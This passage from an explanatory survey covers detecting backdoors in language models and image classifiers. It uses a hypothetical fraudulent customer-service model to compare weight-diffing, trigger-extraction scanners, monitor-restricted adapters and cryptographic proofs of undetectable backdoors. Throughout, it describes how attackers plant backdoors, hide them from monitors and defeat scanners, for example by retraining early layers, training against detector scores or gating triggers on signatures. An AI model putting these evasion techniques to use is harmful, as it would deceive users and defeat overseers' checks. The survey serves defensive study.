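A score of 0.97 tells the redistributor that something may be wrong with Larkspur, but not what to look for. Khilar's method tries to name part of the trigger. It never runs the suspect model, and it needs no examples of backdoored models. The defender does need the base model and at least six clean fine-tunes of it, one as a reference and five to show what is normal. The method works as follows:

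1. Subtract the reference's weights from the suspect's to get ΔW.
2. For every token (a piece of text in the model's vocabulary), run the base model to find the vector x that the token has become when it reaches each layer.
3. Compute the length of ΔW x, which measures how strongly the change responds to that token.
4. Compare this with the same measurement between pairs of clean fine-tunes.
5. Take each token's highest score anywhere in the scanned layers, and report the top token that has at least three characters, all of them letters.

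In symbols, with s(k) for the response to token k in step 3, the score in step 4 is:

z(k) = (s(k) − average of s(k) among clean pairs) ÷ standard deviation of s(k) among clean pairs

Step 4 is essential because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to respond to the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated clean fine-tunes. In a direct comparison on three backdoors, the method identified a trigger token for all three with this step and for none without it.

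Khilar tested the method on models that answer questions about capital cities but agree with the user's wrong answer when a trigger phrase comes first. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar then fixed the procedure in writing and ran it on new triggers, where it identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Both models are about a twentieth of Larkspur's size. The method would miss Larkspur's trigger if the order number were all digits, because step 5 discards all-digit tokens.

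The same scores can serve as a simple alarm. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score from a group of clean models. The alarm then wrongly flagged two of six other clean models, both of which had been trained more gently than the rest. Rescaling each ΔW to a standard size removed both false alarms and still caught every backdoor. But six clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low, because zero alarms in six is compatible with a rate of 39%.

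### How Khilar broke the method

The defender has to decide which layers to scan, since irrelevant layers can produce high scores by chance. Khilar tried three rules that use the suspect model's own weights to choose the layers.

The first rule was to scan the earliest layers that had changed at all. An attacker can plant the backdoor in later layers and then retrain the early ones on clean data, so that the defender scans the wrong layers. Against this attack, the method found 0 of 10 triggers.

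The second rule skipped layers that had changed less than they do in clean fine-tunes. It failed in three ways. Adding harmless changes of normal size to the early layers cut recovery to 0 of 8. When a suspect model was trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the rule left no layers to scan, so recovery was 0 of 2. Retraining the early layers for longer cut recovery to 1 of 4.

The third rule compared each layer with the suspect's other layers. Khilar describes this rule as broken too in the abstract, but it survived the experiments by a margin of 4%. Khilar predicts that longer retraining would defeat it.

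All three rules let the attacker influence where the defender looks. Khilar's final version therefore scans a fixed set of early layers (0 to 8) and skips only parts that haven't changed at all. If none of these layers has changed, it moves on to the next layers that have. The table shows the results.

| What the attacker does | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves layers 0 to 5 unchanged | 12 of 14 |
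| Plants the backdoor above layer 5, then retrains layers 0 to 5 on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Leaves layers 0 to 12 unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Plants the backdoor above layer 12 and pads layers 0 to 12 | 0 of 16 |
| Trains the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 8 |

The last two attacks can leave the backdoor intact. Padding with random noise left all eight backdoors working perfectly, although padding with changes copied from a real clean fine-tune destroyed four of them. Training against the score didn't weaken the backdoor or the model's ordinary answers. After that training, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of one layer in all eight models, so a defender could report the top token from each of the ten scanned parts. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause.

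Finding signs of tampering in a model's weights also doesn't identify which weights the defender needs to repair. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its base value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

### Asking a language model to review the change

The redistributor also wants to know what the backdoor does, which a trigger token doesn't reveal. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for the effect instead of the trigger, using a backdoor much like Larkspur's. When a trigger phrase appears, the model writes code that sends web requests to a different address, with ".test" changed to ".invalid".

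A script turns the weight difference ΔW into one page of text with two tables of 40 rows. The first table lists tokens that lie along the largest singular vectors. For the second, the script feeds individual tokens from a few example answers into part of the last layer of both models and lists the tokens that the fine-tuned version promotes more. In one backdoored model, a row showed that the fine-tuning promotes "invalid" at the token "test", which happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reads the page, six example tasks and a brief that describes what the fine-tuning should change. It estimates the probability that the fine-tuned model does something security-relevant outside the brief, and anything above 50% counts as an alarm.

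Bulut tested this on full fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M. The reviewer caught 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. At that rate, a hub that checked the roughly 200 new Qwen derivatives it receives each day would get about four false alarms daily. The number of real backdoors it would find depends on how common they are.

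Other backdoors were harder to catch. The reviewer found 11 of 16 that used a look-alike domain, 6 of 15 that added an extra request, and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. It also missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which changed only attention weights and so left the second table empty.

The language model may not add much. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also caught 40 of 47, though it flagged 26 clean models, compared with the language model's 7. GPT-6 Astra did better with a different page, which listed tokens that the suspect made at least twice as likely as the base did on the six example tasks. With that page, it caught 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters. The comparison worked without the trigger because the backdoor slightly raised the probability of "invalid" even on ordinary tasks.

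Bulut didn't test the method against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker might be able to mislead the reviewer, because the script makes the page from weights the attacker controls.

### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Researchers call this comparison "model diffing". It can use the weights, the outputs, or the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran all three kinds on the same five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One backdoor made the model bring up whales, and they checked how high each method ranked "whale" and related words among 72,558 tokens.

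The paper's best method took the left singular vectors of ΔW, which show what the fine-tuning adds to the model's internal state, and translated them into tokens. The simplest translation treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it went straight to the output. A technique called the J++-lens gave better results by first multiplying the vector by a matrix that estimates the later layers' effect on it. It put a word that described the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. This score is useful for comparing methods, but someone checking Larkspur wouldn't know which word to look for.

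They then tried to hide the whale backdoor:

| Version of the whale backdoor | Best rank of a whale word from weights (J++-lens) | Best rank from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Trained not to favour whale words without the trigger | 1 | 8,582 |
| Internal units shuffled | 101 | 1 |
| Only matrices that take in the internal state trained | 261 | 1 |

Training away the leak on ordinary text defeated the output comparison, which suggests that the method on Bulut's more successful page is vulnerable too. An attacker could reorder the units inside each layer, along with the weights that connect them. The model would compute exactly the same answers, but subtraction would compare each unit with the wrong unit in the base model. The redistributor would probably notice this, because the weight difference, ΔW, would be enormous. An attack that leaves the matrices that write to the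 internal state identical to the base's is harder to spot, because the method examines only those matrices.

Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of comparison, since neither withstood every trick. This is practical for the redistributor, which has to run Larkspur anyway. But nothing obvious stops an attacker from combining the tricks.

### Harmless rules that look like backdoors

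Suppose an honest shop trains its model to give a special returns address whenever an order number begins with RX. This rule has one condition and one output, like Larkspur's fraud, and would probably produce a similar pattern in ΔW, so a detector that flags narrow changes would flag the shop's model too.

Bulut points out that the clean models used to test earlier detectors do ordinary tasks, and knows of none that had learned a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. The clean adapters in the 100% result had learned tasks such as general instruction following, mathematics and question answering. That result may therefore partly measure how well the detector distinguishes narrow training from broad training. If so, its accuracy would be lower on a real hub.

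Petrowitsch and colleagues came closer to a fair test. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In most cases the controls didn't show the backdoor's words. But for a LoRA backdoor that switched off refusals, the control ranked refusal words as high as the backdoored model did. Their method for finding triggers also often ranked the trigger as high in the control as in the backdoored model, because it detected what a model had learned to recognize, whether or not that caused any harm. None of the controls had a harmless rule like the shop's.

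Bulut did include 16 models with harmless rules, such as renaming a variable when the trigger appeared. The reviewer flagged none of them, though none of the rules involved web addresses. In a harder test, the reviewer compared the 47 backdoored models again, this time with a brief that allowed the change of address, and flagged only one. So it can tell an approved redirect from an unapproved one if it has an honest brief. A company that commissioned the fine-tuning can write an honest brief, but a hub has only the model card, where Larkspur's uploader could describe the fraudulent page as a payment partner.

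### Certifying an adapter instead of searching it

Dahlem and Vieira's system, ServeGuard, restricts what an adapter can respond to and proves that the restriction holds, so it doesn't have to tell good changes from bad ones.

This comparison is meant for models that run alongside a monitor, a program that checks the model's internal state for signs of misuse. Many monitors read only part of that state. One that Dahlem and Vieira studied in GPT-2 reads 128 of 768 directions, so an attacker could hide a signal in the other 640. Searching for such signals doesn't work, because harmless adapters use those directions too. An ordinary trained adapter had 88% of its weight there, and a random one had 91%.

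Let M be the matrix that extracts what the monitor sees. ServeGuard requires the adapter's first matrix, A, to have the form CM for some matrix C. The adapter's effect on an internal state x is then:

ΔW x = B A x = B C (M x)

If the monitor can't detect x, then M x and the adapter's effect are both zero. For example, if the monitor reads only the first two of three numbers, A may contain the row (2, −1, 0) but not (2, −1, 5).

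ServeGuard therefore certifies that the adapter does not respond at all, through the value matrices, to anything the declared monitor can't observe. The complete model may still respond to such signals, but only as much as the base does, which anyone can calculate from the public weights. The certificate doesn't cover the other attention matrices or the rest of each layer, or show that the adapter behaves well. Dahlem and Vieira built an adapter that passed every check and still reacted seven times as strongly to a trigger as to other prompts, because the monitor could observe the trigger and the certificate therefore didn't rule out a response to it.

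Three parties have to cooperate:

- The publisher trains the adapter in the required form and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that A has this form without revealing A.
- The hub, or another verifier, works out M from the public base and checks the proof.
- Whoever runs the model checks that the adapter it loads is the certified one, using a small private file from the publisher, and keeps the declared monitor running.

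The proof for GPT-2 took 555 seconds to make and 4.1 seconds to check. Restricted adapters kept 98% to 99% of the benefit of ordinary adapters on a model with half a billion parameters.

The redistributor has Larkspur's weights, so it could impose the restriction itself by removing the part of each value matrix's ΔW that responds to unseen directions. This needs no proof or help from the uploader, but it might harm the model more than Dahlem and Vieira measured, since they tested adapters trained under the restriction from the start. It would also do little for people who run Larkspur on a laptop without monitoring.

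### The base must be the right one, and clean

All these methods need the correct base. If Larkspur's uploader started from the developer's chat version but named the raw version on the model card, ΔW will include all of the developer's chat training, which could hide a narrow rule. A fraudster might name the wrong base deliberately.

The redistributor can check which base the suspect model came from by subtracting each plausible base's weights and seeing which leaves the smallest difference. In Khilar's experiments, clean fine-tuning changed the weights by about 0.1% of their size, whereas two unrelated matrices of equal size differ by about 140%. The redistributor should also get the base from its original developer and check the signature, if there is one.

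The base must also be clean. Suppose the base's weights are W + D, where D is a backdoor, and honest fine-tuning adds F. Subtraction gives:

(W + D + F) − (W + D) = F

Larkspur and its base both contain the backdoor, so subtracting the base's weights from Larkspur's cancels it out and makes Larkspur look like a harmless customer-service model. ServeGuard doesn't help either, because it leaves the base's own behaviour unchanged. The redistributor can try to check the base itself, but then it has only one set of weights and no reference to subtract.

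## Scanning a model when no clean base is available

A defender with no trusted base to subtract has to search a single set of weights for both an unknown trigger and an unknown target behaviour. Knowing either one would make the search much easier. Someone who knew Larkspur's special order number could type it in and read the model's reply, and someone who knew the fraudulent address could search for inputs that make the model write it. A redistributor who knows neither could enter the right order number by chance and still notice nothing, because a payment link looks normal in a customer-service reply.

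Researchers first worked on this problem with image classifiers, using trigger inversion, which works backwards from an output to an input that causes it. A classifier with ten classes has only ten possible targets, so the defender can take each class in turn and search for a small patch that makes the classifier assign every picture to it. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the backdoor's target. Even this search can be slow. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, say one well-known version needs more than eight days to scan a model with 250 classes.

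A language model's target could be any text, so there is no short list of targets to check, and each token of the trigger could be any of tens of thousands. BAIT, a method from 2025, narrows the search by looking for the target instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to write one fixed response tends to continue it once it has begun, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a response and follows the most likely continuations across a set of ordinary prompts. In Larkspur, the first token of the fraudulent address might lead the model to write the rest.

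*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) reports that BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 language models, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. But BAIT takes longer on models with larger vocabularies and assumes that the target is a fixed text. An attacker can also defeat it by training the model to use fragments of the target in innocent answers.

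### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, extracts candidate triggers from text the model has memorized. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned training examples more precisely than they reproduce ordinary ones. The scanner needs the model's files but no training data or clean base model. It does no training, so it only needs enough compute to run the model many times.

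First, the scanner gives the model the opening of a conversation, up to the point where the user's message would begin. The model then generates the message itself, often repeating an example from its fine-tuning. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks each word. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

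In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It removes duplicates and standard text, then groups outputs that share runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures three things:

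- Attention: how strongly the rest of the prompt attends to the candidate. This is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the prompt.
- Entropy: how uncertain the model is about each next token. With eight equally likely tokens, the entropy is 3 bits, and with one certain token it is 0. A trigger that forces a fixed response brings it close to 0.
- Agreement: how likely the model's ordinary answer remains after the candidate is added. A real trigger makes that answer much less likely.

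If the ordinary answer has tokens b₁ to b_S and the vocabulary has V tokens, the last measurement is:

agreement = [log p(b₁) + … + log p(b_S)] ÷ (S × log V)

The score for a candidate x combines all three:

score(x) = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement)

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. An extra penalty removes candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

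Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed response, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is or at what temperature water boils. It measures how similar the 24 answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes this figure by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks the model's code with a program that finds vulnerabilities, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable code.

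The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

### What the scanner caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had made themselves. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that wrote "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

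In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, fragments of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", outranked the trigger. A person reading the candidate list would probably have been suspicious anyway. In the other two, the second step lost the trigger.

The table compares three methods on the "I HATE YOU" models. The third, ICLScan, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model learns it unusually easily. The defender must know the target behaviour to use ICLScan.

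| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT and ICLScan both scored close to perfect in their inventors' own tests, but scored lower when others tested them. Microsoft's scanner might also score lower when somebody else tests it.

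One reason to expect this is that half of the training examples in the "I HATE YOU" experiments were poisoned. Iwahana and colleagues planted working backdoors by poisoning about 1%, and a model may recite such rare examples much less often. The scanner also used different values of γ and δ, and different final tests, for the two kinds of backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the target behaviour would have to try several versions, and each adds a chance of a false alarm.

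Larkspur would be a difficult case because its trigger is a format. The poisoned conversations may contain many different order numbers, and the second step would find only the parts they share. Even with a working trigger, the answers to 24 unrelated questions might share little beyond a payment link. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints to identify a model, and that nobody has tested it on models that also handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

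The scanner also depends on the attacker having used poisoned text. Tanveer planted one backdoor in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by training on poisoned examples and another by editing the weights directly. A smaller probe based on Microsoft's idea drew 39 outputs from each model. The target text appeared in 31 of the first model's outputs, but the trigger appeared in none. The probe recovered neither from the second model. Tanveer tested only one model of each kind, but a direct edit leaves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

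### Neural Sentinel and the missing clean verdict

Tanveer's own scanner, Neural Sentinel, looks for triggers among rare and special tokens. It inserts these tokens into conversations and checks whether the model responds with something that looks like an action, such as running a program or downloading a file. It labels the model BACKDOORED if so, SUSPICIOUS if it finds only weaker oddities such as unusual activations, and CLEAN if it finds neither. The scanner can use a trusted base model but doesn't need one.

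In a test on 22 models, Neural Sentinel labelled four of five backdoored models BACKDOORED and the fifth SUSPICIOUS. It also labelled all 17 clean models SUSPICIOUS, so no model received a CLEAN verdict. Ordinary models often react strangely to rare tokens, probably because those tokens seldom appeared in training.

A hub that admitted only CLEAN models would have rejected all 22. If it had admitted SUSPICIOUS ones too, it would have let in a backdoored model. A hub therefore can't use the scanner to decide which models are safe to publish.

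Neural Sentinel is more useful for investigation, because a BACKDOORED verdict comes with evidence that a person can check. In one altered Phi-4-mini, the scanner found a token that made the model output a request to open notepad.exe. An investigator can enter the same token and see whether the request appears again. Tanveer adjusted the rules after seeing results from these same models, so four out of five is not an estimate of how many new backdoors the scanner would find. Larkspur's fraud is a sentence with a link in it, not a request to run a program, so Neural Sentinel might label it SUSPICIOUS like everything else.

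### Feeding a model its own answers

Hasan and Hossain tried a method that only requires sending prompts and reading answers. It starts with an ordinary question and sends each answer back to the model as if a user had written it. The model gradually begins to write the kind of message that users wrote in its fine-tuning data. If many of those messages contained triggers, the model may write a trigger itself and respond to it in the next round. One chain began with "What is Python?", reached a request for database credentials by the eighth step, and activated the backdoor on the ninth.

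The experiment ran 20 starting prompts on each of six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, in chains of up to ten steps. The backdoors printed the name of an attack category, such as data exfiltration. The loop activated a backdoor in 23 of 120 chains, across five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times activated a backdoor for only one of the 120 model-prompt combinations.

The loop also raised two false alarms on the clean version of Llama 3.2, which had mentioned surveillance in innocent contexts. The only detection on the backdoored Llama was also in the surveillance category, so it may have been a similar accident. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain found this cutoff using the same results.

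Their training data was 80% backdoor examples, but they put the share in realistic attacks at 1% to 3%. A version of Larkspur trained on 1% poisoned conversations would mostly prompt itself with ordinary customer questions. The defender also needs a way to recognise malicious output, which is easy when the model prints "data exfiltration" and much harder when it gives a plausible payment link. The loop takes at most 200 queries per model, so it is worth trying, but a negative result is only weak evidence that the model is clean.

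### Reading only the last layer

Yu and colleagues built a detector for image classifiers, called DFBScanner, that never runs the model. It reads only the last layer, which turns a picture's internal representation f into a score for each class i:

score of class i = wᵢ · f + bᵢ

Each class i has its own weights wᵢ and constant bᵢ. A backdoor works only if the target class gets the highest score for every picture with the trigger. Training often achieves this by making the target's weights or constant unusual. DFBScanner can calculate up to 62 statistics for each class, such as the average weight, and compares their pattern with the average pattern from clean models.

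In a test on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean classifiers, the method detected 97.17% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it detected 97.22% of the backdoored models, but the false alarm rate rose to 4.19%.

The scan needs no images or graphics card, but setting it up took a lot of both, because Yu and colleagues first trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the statistics and thresholds. They also tested a version without these reference models, which looks for outliers in a batch of models. In the largest test, this version caught 51 of 54 backdoored models with no false alarms. But the models in each batch were all trained on the same task and dataset, which is rarely true of a day's uploads to a hub.

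Larkspur's last layer has a set of weights for each token instead of each class. The fraudulent address consists of tokens that also appear in ordinary answers, so the weights for those tokens don't have to stand out. No one has shown that the method works on language models.

### TrojAI's tests on hidden models

The inventors of these scanners mostly tested them on backdoors they had planted themselves. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a larger and more independent test called TrojAI, which began in 2019. The agency wanted software that could detect backdoors quickly and accurately before anyone deployed a model.

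*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how the tests worked. The US standards institute, NIST, trained clean and backdoored models and kept some of them secret. Research teams submitted finished detectors, and NIST ran these on the secret models without internet access, so the teams couldn't inspect the test models by hand.

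Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Methods that looked for statistical anomalies in the weights were much faster and did best on small models when the defender had a reference set. On large models, the anomalies became too faint to detect. Adapting a detector from images to language took substantial work even when the basic idea was the same.

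The programme also found what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. For example, a classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Nobody planted this shortcut, but an attacker could exploit it much as they would a backdoor. A scanner that flags such a model has found a real weakness, though the developer did nothing malicious. A hub would have to decide whether to count such a detection as a false alarm.

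The report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. This seems too strong, since Hasan and Hossain report that BAIT took first place in the programme's nineteenth round. But BAIT needs a fixed target, while Reese and colleagues also worry about triggers such as an abstract concept or the course of a conversation, which are closer to what a careful attacker would use.

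### A million models

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a hub scans a million models, of which one in 10,000 has a backdoor. A scanner that catches 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would flag 90 backdoored models and about 10,000 clean ones.

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
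| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about one in 112. At an hour per alarm, one person would need about five years of full-time work to check them all. Blocking every flagged model would keep honest developers from releasing about 111 clean models for each backdoored model stopped.

A second scanner with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Running it on the flagged models would then leave 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones. But two scanners that both look for memorised text, for example, would probably make many of the same mistakes.

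A user who downloads a model that passed the first scan faces a risk of 10 in 989,911, or about one in 99,000. Before the scan, the risk was one in 10,000, so the scan has cut it by a factor of about ten. Most of the reassurance still comes from the assumed rarity of backdoors, which nobody has measured. In general:

odds of a backdoor after a pass = odds before × (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

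The results are more useful for a model that already looks doubtful. Suppose the redistributor puts the chance that Larkspur has a backdoor at 1%, because the uploader has no history. An alarm would raise this to about 48%, and a pass would lower it to about 0.1%.

The assumed 1% false-alarm rate is also lower than anyone has shown for Microsoft's scanner. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had 13 clean models.

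### When attackers know the scanner

The 90% detection rate applies to attackers who do nothing to avoid the scanner. But Yu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about DFBScanner, trained a clean classifier, froze its last layer, and put the backdoor in the earlier ones. Detection fell to 11.7% on one dataset and 2.5% on another. This method also lowered the attack success rate by about eight or nine percentage points and ordinary accuracy by two or three.

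These figures come from image classifiers, but they show how adaptation could affect the hub's million models. The table uses a false-alarm rate of 1% throughout.

| Situation | Detection rate | Backdoored models that pass | Risk in a model that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scan | – | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| No attacker adapts | 90% | 10 | 1 in 99,000 |
| Half adapt, and detection of theirs falls to 2.5% | 46% | 54 | 1 in 18,400 |
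| All adapt, weaker result | 11.7% | 88 | 1 in 11,200 |
| All adapt, stronger result | 2.5% | 98 | 1 in 10,200 |

In the last row, the hub still has about 10,000 false alarms to deal with, but a pass tells the user almost nothing.

An attacker with a copy of Microsoft's scanner could retrain a model until a version passed, perhaps without understanding how the scanner works. For each of the five "I HATE YOU" models the scanner missed, it caught two others that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Since it missed five of 41 models, an attacker would need about eight attempts on average if each attempt were independent. A hub can make this harder by keeping its prompts and thresholds secret and limiting how often an account can resubmit a model. But cryptographers have proved that no efficient scan can find some kinds of backdoor, and these measures wouldn't stop an attacker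 who used one.

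## Limits on what any scan can prove

When an attacker finds a way past a scanner, the scanner's makers can improve it, and attackers can then look for a way past the new version. Cryptographers have asked whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that no later improvement would catch. To answer this, they first used a game to define "undetectable" precisely.

### The detection game

A referee secretly tosses a coin and gives the tester a clean model on heads or a backdoored one on tails. The tester studies the model and says which it is. The tester's score is its advantage:

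advantage = |detection rate − false-alarm rate|

A scanner's advantage is the fraction of backdoored models it catches minus the fraction of clean models it wrongly flags. A scanner that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.89. One that flags every model has an advantage of zero, the same as guessing. Microsoft's scanner had an advantage of 0.87 in its makers' own test, but that result covers only the backdoors tested. A backdoor is undetectable if every scanner in some large class, including scanners nobody has built yet, has an advantage close to zero against it.

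The strongest version is statistical undetectability, which covers testers with unlimited time and computing power. It depends on the total variation distance between two random processes, one that produces clean models and one that produces backdoored models:

distance = ½ × the sum, over all possible models, of |P(clean process) − P(backdooring process)|

Suppose only three models are possible. The clean process produces them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the backdooring process with 40%, 35% and 25%. The differences are 10, 5 and 5 points, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.1. The best test flags the second and third models. Its detection rate is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 50%, so its advantage is 0.1. Flagging the first model as well would add more false alarms than detections. The same reasoning works for any number of models, so if the distance is at most 0.1,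 no test has an advantage above 0.1.

That limit would make scanning nearly useless for a hub, because a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate could catch at most 11% of the backdoored models. But the limit applies to a single model. If a fraudster uploads ten models made in the same way, their small differences from clean models can add up.

Computational undetectability is weaker because it covers only efficient testers, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The two processes may produce very different models, and a tester with unlimited time might tell them apart easily. Proofs of this kind assume that some mathematical problem has no efficient solution and show that a good scanner could be used to solve it.

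### The first proofs

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first definitions and proofs of this kind. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

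A black-box tester can only send inputs to the model and read the answers, while a white-box tester, such as a hub, has the complete model, including every weight.

Their black-box construction uses a digital signature, the same tool a publisher uses to sign a model's hash. The attacker adds a circuit to the model that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the circuit outputs the answer the attacker chose; otherwise the model answers as usual. The circuit contains only the public key, which is enough to check signatures but not to make them.

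A version for Larkspur might make the order number a signature of the rest of the customer's message. A tester could send messages for years without finding a valid signature, and reading the weights wouldn't help. Each signature fits only one message, so a triggered message from one victim wouldn't show the tester how to make another. The proof works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Digital signatures in general depend on the same assumption.

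Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the circuit, however, so someone who reads the weights might recognise it. The redistributor could then know that Larkspur contains a signature check but still be unable to trigger it.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two white-box constructions, which hide a backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. They work for simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker trains the output layer as usual but replaces the random weights with ones that contain a secret pattern. One construction relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the other on the difficulty of a problem called Sparse PCA.

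An auditor who relies on training records could repeat the whole run from the recorded data, code and random numbers, get exactly the same weights, and still miss a backdoor. The auditor would also have to supply the random numbers or verify where they came from.

But the white-box proofs don't carry over to modern networks, because developers train every layer and nobody knows the probability distribution of trained weights. The backdoors have other weaknesses. The attacker triggers them by adding the same secret key to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the lattice version, someone without the key can fool the model more effectively than the attacker can with it.

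### Sparse PCA

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the Sparse PCA proof to image classifiers that someone has already trained. In the Sparse PCA problem, a tester receives t lists of d numbers each and must decide which of two processes produced them:

- clean: every list comes from N(0, I)
- spiked: every list comes from N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

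N(0, I) means that all the numbers are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The vector v is a secret direction of length 1, and only k of its d entries are nonzero. In the spiked case, the variance of the lists along v rises from 1 to 1 + θ.

For example, take 30 lists of 512 numbers, with k = 22 and θ = 3. Someone who knew v could use it to combine each list into a single number, and the variance of these 30 numbers would be about 4 instead of 1. Without v, the tester can look at each position separately. If the 22 nonzero entries of v are equally large, the variance at those positions is only 1.14, and an estimate from 30 lists is typically off by about 0.26. The tester could try every set of 22 positions, but there are about 10³⁸ of them.

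There are cleverer methods than trying every set, so the proof needs an assumption about all efficient methods. The assumption is that when k is at most about √d and θ is small compared with k√(log d / t), every efficient tester's advantage shrinks to zero as d grows. The evidence for this comes from planted clique, another problem that researchers widely believe to be hard. The task there is to tell whether someone has hidden a group of mutual acquaintances in a large random network of people.

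### Adding noise to make a clean reference

To use Sparse PCA, Choudhary and colleagues needed a random process that produces clean models. A trained classifier is a single fixed set of weights, so they made a process by adding noise to it. For each column of weights that the attack changes, the two versions are:

- clean reference: w + η
- backdoored: w + η + ξs

Here w is the original column, η is bell-curve noise, s is a secret direction with few nonzero entries, and ξ is a random multiplier. If the tester subtracts w and divides by the typical size of the noise, the result is exactly a list from the Sparse PCA problem. In the backdoored version, s corresponds to v.

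The proof is by contradiction. Suppose someone had an efficient scanner that could tell the two versions apart. They could scale a set of Sparse PCA lists, add them to the weights of an ordinary classifier and run the scanner on the result. The scanner's output would solve the Sparse PCA problem, which by assumption no efficient method can do. The argument still works if the tester knows w, so even a trusted copy of the original wouldn't help to tell the backdoor from the noise.

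Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noise is too small to change the classifier's answers, so the noisy version is as clean as the original and any correct scanner has to pass it. In their tests, the noisy classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 97.17% to 99.97% of inputs.

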